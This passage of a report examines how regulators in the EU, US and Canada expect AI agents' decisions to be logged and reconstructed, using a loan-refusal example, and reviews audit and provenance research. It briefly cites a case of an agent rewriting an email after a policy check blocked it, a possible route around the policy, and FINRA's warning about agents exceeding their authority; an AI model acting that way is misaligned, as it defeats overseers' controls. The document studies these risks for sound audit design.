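Technical standards are supposed to make these general duties concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. For logging, the relevant projects are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026, so a company that designs its logs now risks having to change them.

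There is little guidance on agents. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 25, and the amendment added Article 26 to that list. Those guidelines would be a good place to explain whether a log must contain the assembled prompt. The term "Agentic AI" appears once in the amendment, in a list of technologies that is used to designate the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need such a body, so the mention has little relevance to a credit agent.

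### Are the duties too vague or too heavy?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It says that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log might record that an employee approved the refusal, but not whether the employee had seen the warning about the missing payslip. The paper proposes a minimum record of such interactions. Whether Article 12 already requires one is debatable, since its text mentions events and not working relationships.

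*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* stresses that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not particular architectures. A detailed list of what to record, written in 2024, would probably have omitted the tool definitions and memory notes that matter for agents today. This is a good reason to keep the Act's wording general, but a lender still needs the overdue standards and guidelines to know what to store.

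The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected". They blame delays with standards and national authorities more than the duties themselves. Besides postponing the duties, they offered smaller companies simpler documentation. Recording tool calls added little delay in the gateway test, so assessments, supplier contracts and the secure storage of personal data are probably the larger costs.

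BEUC is concerned that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. The delay probably leaves loan applicants without the AI Act's right to an explanation until at least December 2027. In the meantime they have the GDPR and, since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) of that directive gives consumers a right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment uses automated processing. Applicants who deal with an older agent may wait longer for the AI Act's protection, because the agent's owner can put off the Act's duties by leaving the design largely unchanged.

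## What do regulators in finance and medicine expect?

The AI Act and the GDPR apply across industries, but banks, brokers, hospitals and drug makers also answer to specialised regulators, who can inspect their files and question their staff. Most of these regulators' rules are older than LLM agents, and the rules differ greatly in what a company would have to produce if someone disputed an agent's decision. Suppose an American bank runs the same loan agent as the lender in the earlier example.

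### What the 2011 guidance asked of a model

From April 2011 to April 2026, American banks managed their models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It covered quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A typical example is a conventional credit model that estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%.

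The regulators expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and document each one well enough that a newcomer could understand how it worked and where it was weak. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understood the model, had no stake in it, and had enough influence to get it changed.

To validate a model, the bank examined the theory and data behind it, monitored it in use, and compared its estimates with what later happened. Suppose the model estimates a 20% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers. About 200 should default, and if the defaults are independent, the number will usually be between 175 and 225. If 300 default, the bank knows the model underestimated the risk, and roughly by how much.

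An agent gives the bank much less to compare. The loan agent's output is a refusal, not an estimate, and an applicant who never gets the loan can't show whether they would have repaid it. (Credit models share this second problem, but they at least produce estimates for the people who do get loans.)

The agent also changes too quickly for annual reviews to keep up. Its prompt changed 17 times in six months. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank reviewed each model at least once a year and validated material changes. At this rate, an annual review would cover one of about 34 versions. A borrower who got a loan under version 41 might default two years later, when the bank no longer uses anything resembling that version.

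It's also unclear what the bank should enter in its inventory, because different organisations change the hosted model, the prompt and the income tool at different times. The guidance did cover vendors' products, and a bank that couldn't see inside a product had to rely more on testing its results. But if a supplier introduces a new calculation method in June, a test from May doesn't cover it.

Some of the 2011 practices would still suit an agent. Critical review by an outsider is at least as useful for a prompt as for a credit model. The bank could also run a short set of tests on every prompt version and save full validation for larger changes.

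### The 2026 replacement leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the old guidance with a shorter set of principles, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible, with a narrower definition of a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

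The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

The loan agent would probably fall outside the guidance even without the exclusion for agents, since comparing 36.0% with 35% is simple arithmetic. But if the agent called the bank's own loan-default model, the guidance would cover that model. The bank might then have detailed validation records for the source of one observation in the trace, but nothing comparable for the steps before and after it.

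The OCC bulletin announces that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on model risk in general and on banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. It offers no substitute guidance for agents.

Commentators mostly warned banks not to read the exclusion as permission. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Another opinion article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who challenges them, even if there is no guidance on how to answer. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial companies and stands to gain if they worry about this, expects examiners to use their own judgement where guidance is missing.

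Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had started using their regular inspections to question banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches (ways to shut a system down quickly). The bank therefore needs records to show an examiner, but it had no official description of what they should contain until November.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

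On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners (release 2026-97a) with a covering bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI systems, the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence.

The new framework fills part of the gap left in April. The OCC explains in a footnote that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. It also states that a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks of agents within its existing risk management.

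Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves against it. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) describes a legal analysis that nevertheless suggests banks use the framework to check whether their existing controls are adequate. This seems sensible, since the framework indicates what examiners are likely to ask.

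One of the framework's sixteen components is documentation and auditability. The OCC groups this component with testing, supplier risk and internal audit under "assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. An examiner might therefore ask whether the agent stayed within its limits across a quarter's applications. To explain a single refusal to the applicant, the bank needs the inputs to that run, which a record that satisfies the examiner might not include.

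Other components are more directly relevant to tracing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them, and the right-hand column below shows how they apply to the loan agent.

| Component | What a bank may do | Example for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | Document, before deployment and after material changes, what the agent may do, which systems it may access and when a person must step in | It may call the income tool and refuse loans, but not change an applicant's file |
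| Risk classification | Assess each use for consequences, reversibility, autonomy, explainability and the range of its permissions | A refusal can harm the applicant, and no employee reviews it |
| Data governance | Consider data that the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, as well as data that it receives | The January note on seasonal workers |
| Model risk management | Adapt the frequency of checks to the rate of change, randomness and reliance on suppliers' models | Tests for each of the 17 prompt changes |
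| Compliance | Consider legal duties at every stage, since opacity can make an outcome harder to explain | The reasons in the refusal letter |

The summary repeatedly uses "may", so a bank that skips one of these steps has not broken a rule. Still, anyone who had kept the records in the table would have most of what they needed to reconstruct the March decision. They would mainly lack the income company's calculation.

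The OCC also takes a better approach to risk than the agencies did in April. It allows a bank to classify an agent by the consequences of failure, the agent's authority and the amount of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The loan agent's 35% rule is too simple to be a model under the April definition, but it could justify strong controls under the OCC's approach because it determines who gets credit.

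State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own guide in September 2026. The guide contains questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many state-supervised banks are far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant, so the state guide may well determine what a small bank has to show.

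### Duties towards suppliers

In June 2023, the three federal agencies jointly issued separate guidance on banks' use of outside suppliers. According to Tyche Consulting, it still applies to AI, including uses that the April 2026 guidance leaves out. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for an activity when another company performs it. The agencies describe what a bank should do from choosing a supplier to ending the contract, and they suggest that it negotiate access to information, a right to audit, and terms on subcontractors.

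Before signing, the bank would be expected to know whether the company that supplies the income tool logs its calculations and whether it depends on a payroll service. This works less well for a tool that a developer found in a public registry and connected in an afternoon, because there may be no negotiated contract and the supplier may be one person. The guidance lets banks match their efforts to the risk, but a tool that supplies the decisive figure in a loan refusal is hard to treat as low risk.

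European banks have firmer rights under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts for IT services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The European lender could use these rights if DORA covers it and the income tool is an IT service that supports such a function. DORA does not cover every consumer lender.

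### The reasons for refusing a loan

The American rules closest to requiring a trace come from consumer law rather than model risk rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. "You did not meet our internal standards" is not specific enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used.

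Regulation B has a sample form with standard reasons. The loan refusal could lead to any of these, depending on what the agent relied on:

| What decided the March case | Matching reason on the sample form |
|---|---|
| Repayments of 36.0% against a limit of 35% | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |
| The tool's warning about a missing payslip | Unable to verify income |
| The January note about seasonal workers | Temporary or irregular employment |

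An applicant would respond differently to each reason, by asking for a smaller loan, sending the payslip, or showing a permanent contract. A bank that lets the model pick the most plausible reason from the form cannot be sure it picked the right one, because a model's stated reason can omit the factor that mattered.

The regulation divides credit evaluation systems into statistically sound scoring systems and "judgmental" systems, which include all others. An agent that follows written instructions presumably counts as judgmental. Under the official commentary, the reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to the factors that the person making it actually reviewed. When no person made the decision, the natural substitute is the text that the model received, which the bank can identify only if it kept a copy.

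For 25 months after notifying a consumer, a bank must also keep the application, the refusal notice and any recorded information it used to evaluate the application. The AI Act's minimum is six months. The income tool's reply of €2,140 surely counts as such information. It is less clear whether the prompt does, although it would be odd to keep the income and discard the limit in the prompt that the agent compared it with.

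The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. In the first, the bureau said that complexity doesn't excuse vague reasons. In the second, circular 2023-03, it added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, reported in April that circular 2023-03 still applied. Lenders would still have to give accurate reasons if either circular were withdrawn, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

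American applicants may also be able to dispute the income figure directly with the company that supplied it. If that company is a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name it in the refusal notice. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and file a dispute, which the company normally has 30 days to investigate. This can correct a wrong income without anybody reconstructing the agent's run, but it doesn't reveal what else the agent took into account.

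### Securities firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, has described the tracing problem more directly than the bank regulators have. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* repeats a warning from FINRA's 2026 oversight report that complicated, multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". The same list of risks includes agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them.

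The oversight report suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to systems and data, and restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, and recording which model version was used and when. Ruppert stresses that FINRA's observations create no new requirements, and that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

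Most binding duties come from record-keeping rules that don't mention prompts. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. If a client asks a broker's LLM agent whether to sell a bond fund and the agent emails a recommendation, both the question and the email are business communications. The system message and a memory note about the client's attitude to risk look more like internal workings, so a firm could argue that the rule doesn't cover them.

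In a dispute, that firm could prove what the agent recommended but might not know why. Storing prompts as well as outputs, as FINRA suggests, would mostly solve this problem if the firm stored the complete prompt for every step and not just the client's question.

Ruppert also lists the types of agents that firms are beginning to explore, including agents for customer service, software development, fraud detection and trade execution. The record-keeping rules probably work best for agents that write to clients. An agent that closes a fraud alert communicates with nobody outside the firm, so the firm may keep a record of the agent's reasons only if its own supervisory procedures require it.

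### Canada includes AI in the definition

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) made the opposite choice from the American agencies. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated institutions, including banks and insurers. OSFI's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and requires only that the method process input data to generate results. Refusing a loan is a result, so the loan agent would fit the definition even if it produced no numerical estimate.

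OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of models, rate each model's risk, and match the depth of review and monitoring to that rating. These expectations apply from a model's design to its retirement, and they cover models from outside suppliers. The inventory should record details such as each model's version, owner, data sources, approved uses and limitations.

A Canadian bank would therefore know which version of the agent was approved for use on 3 March, if it counts each prompt as part of the version. It would still have to decide which of 17 prompt changes deserve a new review, the same practical problem that agents posed under SR 11-7. An inventory also describes the system in general, so it wouldn't contain the €2,140 or any other input to one applicant's case.

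### Audit trails in medicine

Medical regulators have long required audit trails, but mainly to show who viewed or changed a record. Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's chart, sends three values to another company's drug-interaction tool, and recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule requires the hospital to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. The log might show that the agent opened the chart at 10:14 and contacted the tool a minute later. This would help someone investigate a suspected leak of patient data, but it wouldn't explain why the agent recommended a lower dose.

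HIPAA reaches further along the supply chain than most financial rules. A company that handles identifiable health information for the hospital is generally a "business associate". It must sign a contract on protecting the data, and the security rule applies to it directly, so the tool company needs its own audit controls. Its records may still cover only access to the data, not how it assessed the interaction.

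American device law gives software makers a separate incentive to explain recommendations. Since 2016, it has exempted certain software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the maker must intend the doctor to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The three values and the source of the interaction warning give the doctor a better basis for that review than a fluent paragraph from the model.

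Drug makers and organisers of clinical trials follow 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records that the agency requires. Their systems need secure, computer-generated audit trails with a time-stamped entry whenever somebody creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

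If an agent in a drug factory changed a purity test result from "failed" to "instrument error", the audit trail should preserve both entries and the time of the change. It would not have to include the prompt, the tool replies or the model's reasoning. Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", which in 1997 presumably meant the work of people at keyboards. A manufacturer could satisfy that wording by recording the agent's account name, which would not show an inspector why the failed result was changed.

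Part 11 also requires companies to keep a history of changes to their system documentation. Whether a prompt counts as documentation is debatable, but a manufacturer that treats it as documentation would have the dated prompt versions that the lender in the loan case lacked.

European regulators have proposed a stricter approach for drug manufacturing. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. Under the draft, manufacturers may use AI for critical tasks only if the model is static and always gives the same output for the same input. They should not use generative AI or LLMs for these tasks, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other tasks, a qualified person has to make sure the output is suitable.

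The draft also calls for records of which features contributed to a model's decisions during testing, and mentions SHAP and LIME as suitable methods. These methods suit a fixed model, such as one that classifies images of tablets, better than they suit an agent, but the draft would not allow an agent to make the critical decision anyway. Manufacturers would therefore have to give up any benefit from agents in those tasks, even if they could show that agents made fewer mistakes than their staff. A final version may be worded differently, so manufacturers should not design their systems around the draft alone.

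The table compares the regimes. "Required" refers to binding rules, and the other entries describe guidance or proposals.

| Regime | What somebody should be able to reconstruct | By whom | Are agents covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | How a model works, its tests and its limits | The bank and its examiners | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | An agent's purpose, permissions, controls and material changes | OCC examiners | Yes, but it sets no requirements for banks |
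| State examiners' guide, September 2026 | Whatever the requested documents show about a bank's AI | State examiners | It covers banks' use of AI |
| US supplier guidance, 2023 | How the bank chose and monitors a supplier | The bank and its examiners | Indirectly, through models and tools from suppliers |
| DORA | Required: the bank's technology contracts, with audit access for critical functions | The bank and its supervisor | Indirectly, if the supplier's service qualifies |
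| Regulation B | Required: the actual reasons for a refusal and the information used, for 25 months | The lender, which must inform the applicant | Yes, whatever method the lender uses |
| US securities rules | Required: business communications and other specified records | The firm, FINRA and the SEC | Yes, but the rules don't mention prompts |
| OSFI Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | A model's version, data sources, approved uses and reviews | The institution and OSFI | Yes, under the broad definition of a model |
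| HIPAA security rule | Required: activity in systems with electronic health information | The hospital, its business associates and the health department | Yes, when an agent uses those systems |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Required: who or what changed a record, when, and the earlier entry | The company and the Food and Drug Administration | Yes, when an agent changes a covered record |
| EU GMP Annex 22, 2025 draft | A static model's tests and the features behind its decisions | The manufacturer and its inspectors | LLMs excluded from critical tasks |

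## What must a log contain for a decision to be reconstructed?

Regulators mostly name the kinds of records they expect and let companies choose the individual fields. The engineers who choose them usually start with monitoring software, which is built mainly to find slow or failing operations. A log that works well for monitoring can still be useless for explaining why a loan was refused.

### What monitoring software records by default

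Monitoring software usually divides a run into spans. Each span covers one operation and has a name, start and end times, and fields that describe the operation. Spans can contain other spans. In the loan run, an outer span would cover the whole run and contain separate spans for the first model call, the call to the income tool and the second model call. An engineer could then see, for example, that the income tool took four of the run's nine seconds.

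OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets common field names for model calls so that different products can read each other's logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these conventions to agents. Both have "Development" status, which means the fields may still change. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says the conventions now have their own repository and also cover MCP, but are not final. Logging software that already uses an older version should keep using it by default, so two agents at the same lender could log the same kind of call with different fields.

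| Information about a model call | Requirement in the convention |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and model provider | Required |
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model that answered, temperature, tokens read and written, reason the model stopped | Recommended |
| Messages sent to the model, including earlier tool calls and their results | Opt-in |
| System instructions | Opt-in |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in, with advice against logging them by default |
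| The model's output | Opt-in |

The opt-in fields contain nearly everything the lender needs to reconstruct the refusal. With the default settings, the lender might learn which model ran at 10:14, that it read 6,200 tokens and wrote 85, and that it stopped normally. The lender would not have the 35% limit, the application or the €2,140 figure. The convention also has no field for a prompt version, so the lender would have to add its own.

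There are good reasons for these defaults. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and many engineers may have access to a monitoring system. Tool definitions can be very long. But an operator that assumes installing the software gives it an audit log will probably discover what is missing only when somebody disputes a decision.

Once the operator turns on content recording, the log contains the messages in the order the model received them, including tool calls and replies matched by an identifier. In the convention's example, a request for the weather in Paris has the same identifier as the reply "rainy, 57°F". The second model call in the loan run would therefore include the income company's reply. The lender should also log the original reply when it arrives, in case the agent summarises it before passing it to the model. Logging software may let users filter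 or shorten messages, so anyone relying on the logged messages should check that setting too.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, begin with the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is how the record is protected against changes. Each element needs its own condition.

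| Condition | What the auditor must be able to determine | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases the run went through, such as retries and approvals | Share of phases the log covers, and the number of steps or amount of time in the missing ones |
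| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | Share of rules that the log is sufficient to check, and the delay before a violation becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the action in motion | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them, and the average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the log unnoticed | Strength of the protection, for example from hash chains or signatures, and the time needed to check it |

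A log can meet any one of these conditions and fail another. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, even if it records every field, it lacks the context an auditor needs to distinguish an ordinary message from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

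Suppose the loan agent takes four relevant actions: it calls the income tool, refuses the loan, updates the customer's file and sends a letter. The log omits the file update, so it covers 3/4 = 75% of the actions. Each action needs four fields. The log has all four for the refusal and the letter, but for the income call it has only the time and the tool's name, not the argument or the reply. On average, the three logged actions have (100% + 100% + 50%) / 3 = 83% of the fields they need.

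That score looks acceptable even though the missing reply contains the figure that the refusal was based on, because the average gives every field the same weight. An operator would do better to list the fields that its decisions depend on and require the log to contain all of them.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets the operator's thresholds for seven of the measures. They give no guidance on where to set those thresholds, and they have not yet audited a deployed system against all five conditions. They also argue only informally that no sixth condition is necessary. For now, the framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a score.

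### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

A policy check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell from the log. Under the paper's Proposition 1, a rule is undecidable from the log if at least one field needed to check it is missing from the records of every step that could contribute to the check.

Consider the rule that the loan agent may refuse a loan as unaffordable only if the repayments exceed the limit in its prompt. Checking it takes three fields: the repayments, the income and the limit. Suppose the log has the repayments of €770, the income of €2,140 and 10,000 other events, but neither the text of the prompt nor its version. Two histories fit this log:

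- The agent had version 41, with a limit of 35%. Repayments were 36.0% of income, so the agent followed the rule.
- A member of staff had switched on an early draft of version 58, with a limit of 40%. Repayments were below the limit, so the agent broke the rule.

The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who relies on it alone must give the same answer for both, and that answer would be wrong for one. Logging another 10,000 events would not help unless one of those events revealed the limit.

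Nian and colleagues describe the proposition as "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. In practice, it is still a strong argument against judging a log by its size. The definition is slightly too strict, however. If the repayments had been 60% of income and the lender had never set a limit above 45%, an auditor could clear the refusal without knowing the version, but the rule would still count as undecidable.

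The proposition covers only rules that a program can check from log fields, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. It does not cover an instruction to refuse applicants who "would struggle to repay", because two careful auditors with a complete log could still disagree about whether the agent had followed it.

An operator can't easily make up for a missing log field later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method could help when a report has passed through several systems and lost its log. But the signal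 has to be in the text from the start, which probably requires the model provider's help, and it can show which agent wrote a passage but not what limit that agent applied.

### The run as a provenance graph

Someone reading a complete list of events must still work out how the events are connected. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues propose recording a run as a provenance graph, a set of items joined by labelled arrows.

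The graph has two main kinds of node. Content nodes hold items such as a prompt, a memory note, a tool's reply or a claim. Event nodes record actions such as a model call or a tool call, each with an actor and a duration. Ordinary logs often put both on one line, for example "check_income, applicant 5512, €2,140". The graph splits this line into three nodes, for the argument, the call and the reply, so that a later claim can point to the reply alone.

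Nine relations can connect the nodes.

| Relation | Meaning | How someone can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item as input | The agent's software logs it |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The agent's software logs it |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The software logs it if it keeps versions; otherwise someone infers it |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The software logs it if it started the step automatically; otherwise it takes a test such as a rerun |
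| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | A test such as a rerun with that thing removed |
| Derive | The content of one item is a reworked version of another's | Someone compares the two, or the agent reports its source |
| Support | The content of an item is a good enough reason for a claim or action | A person or a model judges it, or the agent asserts it |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same time | A person or a model judges it, or the agent asserts it |
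| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority means nobody should rely on an item any more | A person or a model judges it, or the agent asserts it |

There is deliberately no "came after" relation, because each node already has a time and the order of two steps doesn't show that they were connected.

The loan decision would look like this:

1. The first model call *uses* prompt version 41, the application, the income tool's description and the January note about seasonal workers.
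2. It *generates* an argument for the tool, the applicant's number, which *derives* from the application.
3. The tool call *uses* the argument and *generates* the reply of €2,140.
4. The second model call *uses* the reply, together with everything from the first call.
5. It *generates* the claim that repayments are 36.0% of income, which *derives* from the reply and the application, and then the refusal.
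6. The reply and the application *support* the claim. The claim and the 35% limit *support* the refusal.

The agent's software can log every *use* and *generate* arrow, and an employee can check the support for the claim with a calculator. The list has no *depend-on* arrow from the refusal to the January note because no one can tell from the log whether the agent would have decided differently without the note.

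Later events add to the graph without erasing anything. Suppose the income company writes in September that its March figure should have been €2,310. The correction *contradicts* the reply of €2,140 and *invalidates* the claim about 36.0%, but both stay in the graph because they are part of what happened. If the lender then approves the same application, the approval *updates* the refusal. If the new figure instead reflects a pay rise, both figures can be true for their own months, and the graph should contain no contradiction.

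### Support and influence

The graph uses separate arrows for support and influence, following the survey's distinction. Suppose the applicant has a permanent job, but the agent refused the loan partly because of the note about seasonal workers. The refusal *depends on* the note, but the note doesn't *support* it. An employment contract in an attachment the agent never opened could support an approval without having influenced the decision.

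Reviewers can use a rerun to test whether something influenced a decision, but they have to judge whether it supports the decision. Unless they agree in advance how good a reason must be to count as support, they will draw different graphs from the same log.

The applicant in this example would care both whether the evidence supported the refusal and what influenced it. If the lender checked only for support, it might defend the refusal by citing the 36.0% and never discover that an irrelevant note had changed the outcome. Checking only for influence could identify everything that affected the result without showing whether the result was justified.

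The distinction also affects how an operator should spend its money. For an agent that uses tools and memory, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a procedure for judging evidence. They argue that logging in finer detail, perhaps down to individual tokens, would be a mistake because no amount of detail in a log can establish *depend-on* or *support*. This seems right, provided that the log of each step is complete. An operator that saves only summaries would have nothing reliable to rerun.

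### What the survey found missing

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, all but five of them published between 2023 and 2026, and found three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and repairing the damage.
- None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the whole chain from evidence and tool replies through memory to the final answer and any repairs.
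- The descriptions of the systems rarely report any protection of their traces against later changes.

For anyone choosing a product, the benchmark gap is the most serious, because nobody can readily compare how completely two systems reconstruct a run. Each benchmark that labels any of the nine relations labels only one. For example, citation benchmarks label *support*, and benchmarks for tracking untrusted data provide evidence about *depend-on*. None scores whether an agent or its operator repaired the consequences of a mistake.

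A better benchmark would be difficult to build because a run may have several reasonable graphs. For example, annotators might disagree about whether to draw a dependency on a passage that the agent read but did not need. A score against a single "correct" graph would then partly measure agreement between annotators. The survey suggests accepting any of several valid graphs, scoring arrows one by one, or keeping only the arrows that reruns show to be necessary, but it does not choose among these options.

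The survey is not exhaustive. Its search started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions until no new works met the criteria, so it would miss any work outside that citation network. The systems and benchmarks were rated jointly, without an independent second rater. The finding about combined uses is the weakest of the three, because the survey's comparison records only each system's main purpose.

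### Two systems that build such graphs

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for describing where data came from, with records for prompts, model calls and tool calls. The software builds a graph of these records while the agent runs. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code to make the software log the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model logs each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. The software then links each tool call to the model calls that informed it.

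The evaluation uses a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake could spread through thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues give five example queries, such as tracing a decision back to the original sensor data or finding all later decisions that a faulty one affected.

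These queries show that the graph can answer the questions its designers had in mind. They ran on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The paper doesn't report how complete the graphs were, how much the recording slowed the agent, or whether people found mistakes faster. Several queries also start from a decision that somebody has already identified as bad.

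The software records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the underlying design has room for model and tool versions. A graph of the loan run could therefore omit the versions that changed between March and September. The line of code also goes into the tool's program, which the lender can't edit if the tool belongs to the income company, so the lender would have to add the recording on its own side of the call.

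*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs beside OpenAI's Codex and copies the session transcript, so the agent needs no changes. Ordinary code splits the transcript into records. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work, groups those into phases such as inspection or validation, and adds arrows of six types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*. A reviewer can start with the agent's final claim and follow the arrows back to a file, a test or a command.

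In one of two case studies, the agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard, and wrote another test to cover it. The finished code shows only a single function, and the agent reported one successful test run in its final message. But the graph kept the stages separate, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

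In the other case study, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its script failed the first time because an optional piece of software was missing. The graph connected the error to the repair, the successful second attempt and the final report. Both examples are convincing as demonstrations, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with the graph than with the transcript.

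LEDGER warns that everything above the individual records is an interpretation, which may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. It does not yet test whether the system produces the same graph twice from the same session. A *supports* arrow in LEDGER is one model's judgment of another model's work, so a lender shouldn't rely on it without opening the underlying record. PROV-AGENT's arrows come from the software and are more dependable, but they mostly record what each step used and produced, not whether the evidence justified the decision.

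An operator could use both methods, as long as it marks which arrows in the graph the software recorded and which a model inferred. If it keeps the underlying records, it can also build or rebuild the graph years later, but it can't recover unsaved records from a graph.

### A minimum record for one step

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping those records. Suppose each model call reads 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes of text, and a run has ten calls. A lender with 1,000 runs a day would produce about 0.8 gigabytes daily, or roughly 600 gigabytes over Regulation B's 25-month retention period. The total could be much smaller, because each prompt repeats most of the previous one and the lender needs to store the repeated text only once.

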